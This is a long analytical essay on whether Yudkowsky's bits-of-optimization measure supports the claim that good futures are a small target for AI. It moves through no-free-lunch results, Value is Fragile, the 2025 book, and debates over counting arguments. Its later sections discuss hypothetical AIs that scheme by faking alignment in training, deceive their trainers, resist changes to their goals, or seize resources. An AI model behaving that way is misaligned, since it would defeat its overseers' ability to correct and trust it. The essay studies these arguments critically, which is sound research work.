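Yudkowsky wrote that when he spoke to popular audiences about improbable arrangements of atoms, someone usually asked whether creationists make the same argument, that shaking a box of atoms is astonishingly unlikely to produce a working rabbit. He agreed that it is unlikely, but said the logical flaw in the creationist argument is that it leaves out natural selection, which keeps some chance mutations for non-random reasons and so accumulates complexity over billions of years.

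Keeping partial progress can make a small target much faster to reach. Tossing 100 coins together until they all land heads takes about 10³⁰ rounds, but keeping the heads and tossing only the tails again takes about eight. Both methods end with 100 heads, an outcome that measures 100 bits against a baseline of fair tosses.

The example assumes that each head is worth keeping before the others have come up. Natural selection similarly needs each change to be useful when it appears, or at least harmless enough to survive until others join it. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical adaptation that requires ten genes at once, selection would have little to favor if nine of the genes did nothing on their own. So the reply to the creationist doesn't prove that a path of useful steps leads to every organ or protein. The evidence on that question comes from biology, including fossils, genomes and experiments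 like Chaput and Szostak's, and not from calculations of how rare the finished product is.

The creationist argument and Yudkowsky's share a step. Yudkowsky had said that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimization process, and one reader joked that this was a new principle for believers in intelligent design, since a universe highly optimized for life would imply an optimizing agent. But an optimization process, as Yudkowsky used the term, need not be an agent, and natural selection is one of his two main examples. A result that chance can't explain may come from a mind or from a mindless process that retains what works, and the number of bits doesn't show which.

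### No free lunch

Legg added that Yudkowsky could deny his objection only if he were a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) summarizes the theorem as showing that all optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite environments. The theorem assumes that an algorithm never tries the same option twice.

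Three boxes can each be empty or contain a prize, which gives eight ways of filling them, and we count all eight equally. Whichever box a searcher opens first contains a prize in four of the eight cases. Whatever the searcher finds there, the next box contains a prize in half of the remaining cases. The searcher learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one, so no rule for choosing the next box does better than any other.

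Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that act and receive rewards, as in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. He considered environments that have a finite number of states and never return to a state they have left, and he gave equal weight to all environments of the same size. For every environment that gives a certain reward for an action in some state, there is an otherwise identical one that gives a different reward. The agent can't tell them apart until it has acted, so the differences cancel when its rewards are averaged over all the environments. Every agent therefore gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards.

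Legg's remark follows from this. If every ranking of outcomes were equally likely, slopes would on average not lead toward the target, and its difficulty would depend only on its rarity. Rankings with useful slopes are scarce among all possible rankings. Eight positions in a row can be ranked in 40,320 ways without ties, and in only 128 of these, or one in 315, does the ranking rise to a single peak and then fall. For 20 positions, the proportion is about one in 4.6 trillion.

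But the problems that people and animals face don't come from a uniform draw over all rankings. A slightly longer lever usually works about as well as the original, and a slightly different route to work takes about the same time. In Hibbard's equally weighted collection of environments, past behaviour gives no information about future behaviour, so he concluded that a useful measure of intelligence has to favour environments in which agents can learn from experience. The weights also need to be chosen carefully, because Hibbard showed that changing the programming language in which Legg and Hutter's measure counts program length can make a single environment account for almost all of every agent's relative score.

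### Active information

William Dembski, a prominent advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks built a measure of their own on the no-free-lunch result. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, start from the chance p that a random query hits the target and the chance q that some actual search hits it. They define three quantities:

- Endogenous information, −log₂ p, is the difficulty of the problem for random search.
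- Exogenous information, −log₂ q, is the difficulty that remains for the actual search.
- Active information is the difference between them, which equals log₂(q/p).

Endogenous information is Yudkowsky's formula applied to an outcome that only just reaches the target, with every possibility counted equally. Active information adds a term for the search itself, which his formula lacks.

Their example is a lock with five wheels of ten digits each, and a thief who has time to try eight combinations. Eight chances in 100,000 correspond to 13.6 bits of endogenous information. If the thief gets a correct tip that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the figure falls to 8.6 bits. The tip therefore provides 5 bits of active information. A false tip makes the active information negative. If the thief believes that all the digits are odd, the search will certainly fail, and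 random guessing would have been better.

This is a sound way to account for information, and it describes Legg's point well, since the meter on the 100 switches supplies nearly all of the information the search needs. Dembski and Marks accept that some algorithms do well on a wide range of problems. They see no contradiction in this, because those algorithms draw on knowledge about the problem. They go further when they write that this knowledge "does not magically materialize" but results from the programmer's decisions about how to build it into the search.

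That may be a fair description of software, but applied to living things it would suggest that somebody had to supply the information natural selection uses. The mathematics doesn't support this. A search can benefit from a slope that nobody put there and nobody knows about, as water does when it runs to the bottom of a valley. Dembski and Marks count knowledge of where the target is and structure in the space itself as the same kind of help, though only the knowledge has to come from somebody.

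Their definition also counts repeated guessing as information. They calculate that when success is unlikely, Q blind queries supply log₂ Q bits of active information. Two queries therefore supply one bit and 1,024 supply ten, even though the person making them has learned nothing about the target. By this rule, the size of Keefe and Szostak's library supplied nearly all of the 37 bits needed to find an ATP-binding protein.

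A defender could ask why the world has such convenient slopes when useful rankings are so scarce among all possible ones. Yudkowsky similarly goes from the difficulty of a problem to the difficulty of finding an algorithm for it. The answer again depends on the baseline. Single-peaked rankings are one in 4.6 trillion if all rankings of 20 positions are equally likely, and no one has a reason to think that physics makes them equally likely. Dembski and Marks justify equal probabilities by the principle of insufficient reason, an 18th-century rule for someone who knows nothing about the possibilities. But we know a good deal about proteins, for example that a protein often still works after one of its amino acids is changed.

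The choice of target matters here as well. Dembski and Marks consider a search for one specific sequence, a form of cytochrome c with 113 amino acids. There are about 10¹⁴⁷ possible sequences of that length. Knowing how often each amino acid occurs reduces the number to about 6 × 10¹¹¹, which they call "still enormous". But natural selection could have kept any sequence that worked well enough, and the number of such sequences is unknown. The ATP experiment's figure of 37 bits can't settle it, because binding ATP is a simpler task, but the experiment does show how much the count for one exact sequence can differ from the count for any sequence that works.

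## How the measure became an argument about alignment

Yudkowsky introduced his measure to describe how powerful an optimizer is. Less than five months later, he used the same picture of a small target in a large space to argue that an AI whose goals didn't come from human values would leave a future with almost nothing of worth. He built this argument over several posts, without deriving it from the formula, and moved from counting outcomes to counting minds and goals.

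### Possible minds

*Optimization* opens with the biologist Richard Dawkins's remark that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive. Dawkins was comparing outcomes, since few arrangements of an animal's matter would live. People use "good" both for what they want for its own sake and for whatever helps them get it, but later in the post Yudkowsky warns that this doesn't mean all powerful optimizers share one preference ordering. He writes that some possible minds will steer the future into regions that are not good.

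A single example would prove that claim, which leaves open whether such minds are common or whether anyone would build one. The claim builds on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, which Yudkowsky wrote in June 2008, before he published the measure. He imagined a map of minds on which all humans fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot are minds smarter than ours that would still count as people, then everything those minds might grow into, then all other minds. He thought asking what "AIs" will do was a trick question, because two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

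A trillion bits or fewer can specify about 2 to the trillionth power minds. Yudkowsky concluded that a claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has that many chances to be true. He advised against saying that all minds, or no minds, do a given thing.

This advice applies equally to good and bad minds. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of those minds were benevolent, there would still be about 2 to the power of 999,999,999,000 benevolent ones. The size of the space is a reason to think both kinds are possible, but it doesn't show how common each is.

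### The lottery ticket

In December 2008, Yudkowsky moved from arguing about what is possible to arguing about what is probable. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* describes a man who, when a reporter asked about his chances in a new Australian lottery, answered "Fifty-fifty", since he would either win or not. He treated winning and not winning as equally likely, when he should have treated every combination of balls as equally likely.

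Yudkowsky called "You won't win the lottery" an antiprediction. It follows from giving a tiny part of the possibilities no more than its share of probability, though it can sound like a bold forecast. He made the same kind of prediction about aliens, that they would have no sense of humour. To him, this meant only that their minds would fall outside the small part of the space of possible minds that has one. People hear it as a specific claim because every mind they know has a sense of humour.

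Yudkowsky said that such predictions are close to what one gets by spreading probability as evenly as possible. But what counts as even depends on the scale, as it did for the gardener's lawn and as his own example about time shows. He argued that an AI that improves itself explosively would probably take either less than a week or more than a century, because the range between them is narrow on an exponential scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe. If every point on that scale is equally likely, the AI has about an 80% chance of finishing within a week. If every second is equally likely, the chance is about one in 700 billion. Both scales make a time between a week and a century improbable, but the first makes less than a week the most likely result, while the second makes more than a century the most likely. Yudkowsky admitted that this was a naive version of his argument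 about timing.

Carl Shulman, who later wrote with Yudkowsky, questioned the prediction about humour. He expected useful traits to arise often, so he thought humans probably have a good share of the common ones. Another reader replied that a mind that lived alone would have no use for humour. Both were considering how minds come about, which the lottery comparison leaves out.

Yudkowsky returned to the lottery in January 2009, in the comments under *Value is Fragile*. The post argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with detailed, reliable inheritance from human morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. He estimated that this thesis relied on 75% of his posts on the blog, but he denied in the comments that it was an ordinary chain of steps. He compared it to explaining why a randomly chosen lottery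 ticket won't win: "big space, small target, poor aim". He wrote that the good outcome disappears when the targeting information does, and that the hard part was refuting each new argument for why the information would reappear by itself.

The "poor aim" must belong to the people or the process that gave the AI its goals, because a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips has excellent aim and gets paperclips. The lottery ticket therefore stands for a goal drawn from the goal space. A lottery machine is designed to make every combination equally likely, but nobody has designed a process that makes every goal equally likely.

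### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky didn't set the argument out formally, but it has roughly these premises:

1. Good outcomes are a tiny share of the outcome space.
2. A powerful optimizer reaches outcomes that rank high in its own preference ordering.
3. Those outcomes are good only if its ordering matches ours closely enough.
4. A close enough match requires information about human values, which doesn't get into an AI by accident.

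It follows that a powerful AI will produce a bad outcome unless someone deliberately gets that information into it.

The 2008 measure supplies only the premise that a powerful optimizer reaches outcomes high in its own ordering. This is true by definition, because a large number of bits means that the outcome ranks high in that ordering. The definition doesn't establish whether a particular AI will be powerful.

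The measure can illustrate how rare good outcomes are, using cases like the Corolla, but it can't establish that they are rare. To apply it to the future, someone would first have to know what share of possible futures are good, if anyone can know that.

The rarity of good outcomes matters to the argument only because the optimizer ranks outcomes differently than we do. If nine in ten outcomes were good, an optimizer with goals unrelated to ours would still usually reach a good one.

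The need for a close match requires its own support, and *Value is Fragile* offers thought experiments. One is about a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that come with discovery, love and friendship, but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or helped anyone. A third values everything people value except conscious experience, so it makes genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. (Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this last mind was possible.)

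These cases make it plausible that leaving certain single values out of a powerful enough optimizer would be disastrous. Yudkowsky added that not every omission would be. The cases therefore don't show how closely an AI's values must match human values in general, or how likely an AI is to lack one of the crucial ones.

### Where the information could come from

The premise that the information doesn't arrive by accident also needs separate support. Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that boredom is universal. Any mind that learns has to divide its time between exploring new options and using the best one it has found. He thought the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers, agents that choose whatever they expect to score highest by their own measure, would explore only as much as was efficient and then keep repeating the best option. He considered wanting novelty for its own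 sake a peculiarity that natural selection had given humans.

One commenter doubted this, arguing that a mutation might more easily produce a creature that keeps exploring than one that explores for a while and then stops. The commenter also wanted any claim about a "vast majority" to give more weight to minds that win out under natural selection. Another comment gave estimates of how likely two kinds of mind were to have something similar to three human traits.

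| Trait | Evolved aliens | AI made carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Boredom that wants steady novelty | Medium | Low |
| Sense of humour | Low | Low |

The highest estimate was based on the idea that natural selection can produce learning from reward more easily than planning by consequences. The estimates are guesses, and a reader promptly asked for the arguments behind them. But they differ between the columns because the two kinds of mind come about in different ways. So if the process that makes an AI resembles the one that made us in the right respects, the AI could acquire some of the information about human values without anyone putting it there.

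Another reader thought much of the information was replaceable. Deep Blue's function for scoring chess positions had 8,000 parts, but the reader argued that someone who lost them all could rebuild an equally good machine knowing only that it should win at chess. On this view, human values are also details of implementation. The reply was to imagine a Deep Blue that took joy in those 8,000 parts whether or not it won. Losing them would be a disaster for that machine, and winning would not make up for it.

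The reply is right about people. Natural selection may have given us love and curiosity because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but we value them for themselves. An AI that knew only their evolutionary function would miss most of what we care about. This doesn't settle whether an AI could recover human values by studying people, who still have them.

### When the ordinary background disappears

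A small target alone doesn't make a powerful optimizer worse than chance. Suppose only one of 1,024 possible outcomes is good, and an optimizer's favourite is equally likely to be any of them. The optimizer always reaches its favourite, so it exerts 10 bits of optimization power, but the result is good one time in 1,024, the same as with a random draw.

But people don't live in a randomly selected world. Air, moderate temperatures, crops and working institutions already exist, and most of what people do doesn't disrupt them. A shopkeeper who cares only about money can't remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and wouldn't gain from trying. The argument is most convincing as a claim about what happens to these existing conditions once an optimizer is powerful enough to replace them.

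Suppose people can survive only if 20 conditions stay within certain limits, as all 20 now do. An optimizer that doesn't care about people resets some of these conditions for its own purposes, and each one it resets has a one in ten chance of staying within its limits. People have a one in ten chance of surviving a weak optimizer that resets only one condition, but if a more powerful one resets all 20 independently, their chance falls to one in 10²⁰, which would make survival a 66-bit coincidence. These numbers are invented to illustrate how an indifferent optimizer becomes more dangerous as it gains power, even if its goal stays the same.

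The optimizer also needs a reason to disturb conditions it doesn't care about. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) argued that human survival requires scarce resources, which an AI may have other uses for. A superintelligent AI might, for example, harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If using that energy advanced its goals more than supporting human life did, people would be unlikely to survive, even though the AI bore them no malice.

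This version of the argument still assumes that nothing stops the AI. One commenter under *Value is Fragile* agreed that relentlessly optimizing an imprecisely chosen goal would probably produce a dull universe, but added that nobody can do so without gaining and keeping an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Otherwise, competitors would get in the way, and the future would depend on all their goals and how they dealt with each other.

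The argument also uses two baselines, the ordinary world and the set of all physically possible arrangements. Tolerable outcomes are common in the ordinary world but rare among all possible arrangements, and the danger comes from an optimizer that can produce arrangements outside the ordinary world. Yudkowsky's measure uses random selection as its baseline, so it takes no account of the ordinary world.

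### Paperclips are a small target too

A paperclip weighing one gram contains about 10²² atoms, and hardly any arrangement of those atoms is a paperclip. A universe full of paperclips is far less likely still to come about at random. Yudkowsky made this point himself in *Value is Fragile*, writing that paperclips "don't materialize from nowhere for a paperclip maximizer". He summed it up as "No free lunch", by which he meant that valuable things appear only because something that values them acts to create them. (The no-free-lunch theorem about search is a different claim.)

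The rarity of an outcome therefore shows that reaching it takes power, but not which outcome a powerful optimizer will choose. Suppose a space has 1,024 equally likely outcomes, one of them a flourishing civilization, another a universe of paperclips, and the remaining 1,022 different kinds of rubble. An optimizer with 10 bits of power can reach either the civilization or the paperclips, and will choose whichever it ranks first. Someone who knows only that it exerted 10 bits can't tell which it chose.

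If "big space, small target" were enough to show that an AI would miss a good future, it would also show that a paperclip maximizer would miss its paperclips. Any difference between the two cases must come from the AI's goals. To conclude that paperclips, or something equally worthless, are more likely than civilization, one needs to know how likely an AI is to have each goal.

*Value is Fragile* blurs this distinction a little by describing a future without human values both as noise and as a universe tiled with paperclips. Neither has any value to us, which is presumably why Yudkowsky wrote "moral noise", but they are physical opposites. Random noise is what remains when nothing optimizes, and it scores close to zero bits on almost any ordering, while a universe of paperclips takes an enormous amount of optimization.

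Hanson asked in a comment on the post whether the universe was terribly lucky to produce human-like values, if they are so rare. Yudkowsky answered that we judge the path evolution took by the values it gave us, so the path looks fortunate to us. A paperclip maximizer could likewise think it was lucky that an accident made it want paperclips. This answer explains why our existence needn't be surprising, but it also means that the rarity of our values gives no special reason to expect them to disappear. Whether they disappear depends on what creates the next powerful minds and whether it passes our values on to them.

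### Counting goals explicitly

Later statements of the argument rely less on the rarity of outcomes. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues described the challenge as selecting, from an enormous space of possible minds, an AI that prefers to be Friendly. They observed that most random changes to values would be even less desirable than leaving values fixed forever. They also suggested that an AI might learn human values by observing people, asking questions or scanning brains, so programmers would not need to write them down.

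In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky replaced the single picture with four theses:

- An AI that improves itself could gain power quickly enough to determine most of what happens afterwards.
- A capable mind can have almost any goal.
- Human values are complex, in the sense that even their shortest description is long.
- For most goals, it helps to acquire matter and energy and to prevent changes to the goal.

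The first of these, if true, answers the worry about competitors. Yudkowsky supported the second with an argument that doesn't involve counting. If a machine can work out how many paperclips each action would lead to, someone can turn it into a paperclip maximizer by connecting its answers to its actions. This proves only that such a machine is possible. Yudkowsky noted that an AI with "nice" preferences would have equally little reason to discard them.

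The rarity of outcomes isn't among the four theses. Yudkowsky still defined optimization as hitting narrow targets in a search space, but he thought a target's narrowness didn't correspond very directly to most of what we can observe in history. The argument about AI preferences relied on the length of the description of human values instead of the smallness of the target. "Most goals" also implies some way of weighting goals, which he didn't specify in his summary.

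A reader had asked for such a weighting in 2009, complaining that the central claim of *Value is Fragile* was not properly defined. The reader wanted Yudkowsky to specify a way of listing possible utility functions and to say that a random sample from the list would be dull. *Random utility function*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanations to which Yudkowsky contributed, later did almost exactly this. It draws the function at random from compact formal descriptions, for example with the Solomonoff prior, and restates the complexity of value as the claim that the best outcome attainable under such a function almost certainly has near-zero value.

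Under this prior, goals with longer descriptions are rarer. A utility function whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the bits now measure the rarity of a goal instead of an outcome.

A long description doesn't by itself show that good goals are rare, because many different utility functions might lead to good futures, and their probabilities add up. The length of the shortest program for human values therefore sets a lower limit on the chance of drawing a good goal, not an upper one. The Arbital entry also stresses that drawing a utility function at random is different from drawing one from the goals that agents actually have. Even if good goals are rare among random programs, that doesn't give the probability that an AI trained by engineers will have one.

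### The lottery in 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fifth chapter begins with birdlike aliens who care deeply about having a prime number of stones in their nests. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most other alien species wouldn't choose a civilization in which every home had a large prime number of stones, because there are so many other things to want. They call this an easy prediction, like predicting that a lottery ticket won't win. They say that most powerful AIs made by anything like current methods wouldn't choose a future full of happy, free people either.

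This is still a claim about rarity, but the rarity of preferences. Unlike the 2009 comment, it refers to current methods, so it covers only AIs produced by a certain kind of process. A reader who quoted the passage in *IABIED misc discussion thread* granted that narrow targets are easier to miss than broad ones, but thought it would take further reasons to conclude that an AI's makers will miss.

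Yudkowsky and Soares base those reasons on how AIs are trained. On the *Orthogonality* page of the book's online supplement, they write that even if almost any goal is possible, a particular goal may be easy or hard to instil. They refer to the book's fourth chapter for that. It is about gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small corrections. They believe that gradient descent disproportionately favours complex, weird and unintended preferences. Such a bias would support their conclusion without any count of possible goals. If it doesn't exist, the lottery comparison can't support the conclusion instead, because training would then not resemble a blind draw.

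Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, considers whether an AI might pick up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want". If it did, even a billionth of the universe's resources would be plenty for humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would acquire that preference, and they think its other preferences would distort that one if it did. People trying to preserve nature might still remove painful parasites from it, and an AI might similarly alter the people it preserved.

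They also list ways an AI could misread the preference, which they offer as examples rather than predictions. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish that humanity be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes. The list shows that "caring a little" can mean many things, but its length doesn't indicate how likely an AI is to settle on any of them.

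The old claim about outcomes remains in one sentence on that page, which states that flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to the overwhelming majority of problems. This avoids the difficulty with the paperclips because it concerns which outcomes rank highest under most goals. Deriving a probability from it still requires a weighting of goals.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares reduce the amount of information the AI would need. It would be enough for the AI to internalize a goal that points at people and at what they are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser and knew more. Nobody would need to list and weight every human desire. They think humanity could in principle manage this one day, but not with today's training methods or under the pressure of a race. The difficulty would then be in making an AI adopt that one goal, however long a full description of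 human values would be.

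## Whether the measure shows how small the region of good outcomes is

"Good outcomes are a small target" can be a statement about any of four quantities:

- the share of outcomes that are good, which depends on the outcome space, the baseline and how good an outcome must be to count
- the description length of human values, which is the length of the shortest exact statement of what people want
- the share of goals that lead to good outcomes, which depends on how likely an AI is to end up with each goal
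- the information needed to hit the target, meaning how much someone must add to the process that makes an AI before its goals lead to a good outcome

Yudkowsky's formula takes the share of good outcomes as an input, and it has no term for description length, the share of goals or missing information.

### Rare targets and complicated ones

A target's rarity in bits can be far larger or far smaller than the length of its description. A string of 100 zeros is a 100-bit target, but the phrase "a hundred zeros" describes it completely.

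Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings and calls a string good if its coin lands heads. About half the strings are good, so hitting the target takes only 1 bit of optimization. But the shortest description of the good strings is almost certainly about as long as the full list of tosses, which takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits, or about 10³⁰.

A long description of human values therefore wouldn't show that good futures are rare. Someone whose food preferences fill a notebook may still enjoy half the dishes on any menu. A rare outcome isn't necessarily complex either. A universe of paperclips is extremely rare among arrangements of matter, but takes only a few words to describe.

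### Ten bits for any goal

An optimizer that always reaches the outcome it ranks first among 1,024 equally likely ones, as in the earlier example, scores 10 bits whichever outcome that is. If only one outcome is good and every preference ordering is equally likely, the chance of a good outcome is 1 in 1,024. Suppose instead that the optimizer is an AI whose training puts half the probability on orderings that rank the good outcome first, and spreads the other half evenly over all orderings. The chance of a good outcome is then 1/2 + 1/2,048, or just over 50%.

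| | Even draw | Half the probability on our favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the good outcome | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| AI's optimization power | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Length of a typical full ordering | 8,769 bits | 8,769 bits |
| Chance of a good outcome | 1 in 1,024 | just over 1 in 2 |
| Information still needed | 10 bits | 1 bit |

Specifying a full ordering of the 1,024 outcomes takes about 8,769 bits, but only the top-ranked outcome matters here, and specifying that takes 10 bits. If all goals are equally likely, the rarity of the outcome, the AI's power and the missing information are all 10 bits, so they are easy to confuse. They are no longer all equal when some goals are more likely than others.

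More power makes the good outcome more likely only if the AI has the right goal. A weaker AI might land at random in the top half of its ordering of the 1,024 outcomes. If it ranks the good outcome first, it has a one in 512 chance of reaching it. Each further halving of the range doubles that chance, until the AI is certain to succeed. But if its ordering is chosen at random, with all orderings equally likely, the chance stays at one in 1,024 however powerful the AI becomes.

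### How good an outcome has to be

The size of the target also depends on the cut-off for a good outcome. Suppose that people survive in 256 of the 1,024 outcomes, live decently in 16 of those, and have a near-best future in just one. The target is then 2 bits if survival counts as good, 6 bits if people must live decently, and 10 bits if the future must be near-best. An AI with a random preference ordering would hit it one time in 4, 64 or 1,024, respectively. These figures are invented, but a stricter cut-off would also make the real target smaller.

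Yudkowsky has made claims about more than one cut-off for a good outcome. *Value is Fragile* is about whether the future will contain anything of much worth, while the title of his 2025 book with Soares is about survival. An AI that left people in peace on Earth and used every other star system for its own purposes would let them survive, and perhaps live well. Anyone who thinks value grows with the number of flourishing people would still consider this future far worse than the best one. Evidence that near-best futures are rare is therefore not evidence that survival is rare.

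Near-best futures can also be rare by definition. If "near-best" means the top millionth of all possible futures, it is a 20-bit target in any world, even one where every future is pleasant.

Early readers of *Value is Fragile* had trouble with the cut-off between good and bad futures. One asked about the Kzinti, warlike aliens from science fiction whose ideal world has exploration and technology, but also duels to the death and females without full minds. The reader found their morality repugnant but did not think such a world worthless. Another asked how a paperclip maximizer could be "dull" if it had mastered nuclear fusion, space travel and the dismantling of planets. An ordering of futures can't settle these questions, because it doesn't include a cut-off.

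### How much a small error costs

The argument about fragility is about AIs whose values are close to ours but slightly wrong. If a small error destroys nearly all the value, then goals that almost match ours don't count as good, and good goals are much rarer than they would otherwise be. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examines this claim in *An even deeper atheism*. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if one begins to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI produces from it "falls off rapidly".

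The description length shows how rare acceptable specifications are only if no error is tolerable. A thousand bytes is 8,000 bits. If every bit has to be right, a random string of that length has one chance in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ of being good enough. If only 100 bits matter for survival and the rest are refinements, the chance is one in 2¹⁰⁰, which is still tiny but 2⁷⁹⁰⁰ times larger.

The best general argument for fragility that Carlsmith had found is "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. In the extremal version, the AI's slightly wrong values agree well with the true ones among ordinary options, but a powerful optimizer searches far beyond those, where the two no longer agree. The option that the AI ranks highest is then worth no more, on average, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost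 nothing to us.

Suppose an AI scores every option correctly, except that one in 10,000 has a flaw that gives it an enormous score regardless of its true worth. If the AI examines 100 options, it has only about a 1% chance of including a flawed one, so it nearly always picks the best of the hundred. If it examines a million, about 100 will be flawed and it will pick one of those, which on average is worth the same as an option chosen at random. The first search exerts about 7 bits of optimization power, measured by the AI's own ranking, and the second about 20.

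But greater power doesn't always have this effect. If the AI's score for every option is within 0.01 of the true value, the option it scores highest is at most 0.02 worse than the best one, no matter how many it examines. Fragility therefore depends on whether the errors stay small across all the options the AI can reach. Carlsmith didn't consider the argument airtight, and said that its supporters need to explain much more about when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cited the researcher Katja Grace, who observed that Yudkowsky's examples, such as removing boredom, are quite specific kinds of slight difference.

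He tests the argument mainly by applying it to people. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or bliss inside a simulation, two futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If small differences were always ruinous under extreme optimization, most people would be paperclip maximizers to each other, and a person might even become one to their own earlier self after reading a book.

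Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. Yudkowsky could answer that humans would come to agree if they reflected long enough, but Carlsmith calls that a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. His objection shows that the general argument needs a premise about which differences in values are harmless, because without one it wrongly implies that these people's values would also lead to disaster. The objection doesn't prove that an AI's values could safely differ from ours, since an AI may differ from us much more than we differ from each other.

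### A claim about "most" goals needs a distribution

In 2009 Tim Tyler, who had criticized the measure the year before, complained that the central claim of *Value is Fragile* was undefined. He allowed that the claim might well be true of a typical list of utility functions that puts the shortest first. But he was right that part of the argument was missing, because "almost all" of infinitely many goals has no meaning without a distribution over them.

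In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to every possible world. He then puts a probability distribution over all such functions and asks which choices a rational agent would make. Counting desires cannot answer this, because if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each. With a distribution, one can ask whether an act on a menu of n options has more than a 1/n chance of being the agent's choice.

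Gallow tested the idea that almost any goal would lead a superintelligent AI to protect itself and gather resources. He found three weaker tendencies: to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to prefer choices that open up more choices later. He found no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. For example, an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk quickly would waste time if it stopped to take over anything. He concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

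Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that desires are drawn at random, though he thought it fair to object that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do it. His calculation concerns choices, so it gives no figure for the share of goals that lead to good futures. It does show that the usual conclusion need not follow from a random draw over goals alone.

### Counting functions and counting programs

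In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the inference from "there are more goals of this kind" to "an AI will probably have one". They were responding to an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its makers' aims while pursuing its own. According to that argument, there are "more" schemers because a schemer can have almost any ultimate goal and still behave well during training, whereas an honest AI needs a fairly specific one.

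They answered with a parody about a neural network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, with 19,999 possible answers to each. In the experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right and give any answers to the rest has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions are useless at addition. By the same reasoning, training should almost never produce a network that can add, but networks do learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

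If all functions that fit the 992 problems count equally, the one that adds correctly everywhere is a target of about 1.4 billion bits. The training answers supply at most about 14,000 bits. The rest must come from the way networks and their training favour some functions over others. Other experiments that Belrose and Pope cite had shown that some networks fit their training data and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training avoids them.

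Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason, which Dembski and Marks relied on. Its results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, as the earlier examples with split outcomes showed. Belrose and Pope rejected the principle altogether and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That figure doesn't follow from their parody, because showing that an argument for scheming is bad doesn't show how likely scheming is. They needed other evidence about what training favours.

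Carlsmith, who had set out the argument in his own study of scheming, preferred a "hazy" version. He claimed only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope replied that one could say the same about networks that fail to generalize. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but noted that both kinds of argument they examined ignore the path that training takes, and that he had also given arguments that consider it. Belrose defended the title against a charge of exaggeration by saying that negligible evidence can fairly count as none.

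Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, both alignment researchers, argued in the comments for a different way of counting, because more networks implement a simple function than a complicated one. For example, if programs are exactly 20 bits long and any unused bits can hold anything, a function that needs 5 bits has 2¹⁵ versions and one that needs 15 bits has 2⁵. A random program is therefore 1,024 times more likely to implement the simpler function. Counting this way can predict that networks will learn addition, because a rule for adding is much shorter than a list of arbitrary answers.

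This is a good reply to the parody, but the argument now has to show that harmful goals are more likely than harmless ones, given training's bias towards some networks over others. A simple goal isn't necessarily a good one, so the bias towards simplicity could make either kind more likely.

The dispute resumed after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing. The list of goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than the list that contains only "helpfulness". Equivalently, a program that specifies only "the goal is" and lets random bits fill in the rest is shorter than one that also spells out "helpfulness". He added that if an AI is capable enough to deceive its trainers, almost any goal is compatible with good behaviour in training, because the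 AI can behave well to get through it. One reader who had rated the core of Belrose and Pope's essay +9 lowered the rating to +1 after reading Byrnes's argument.

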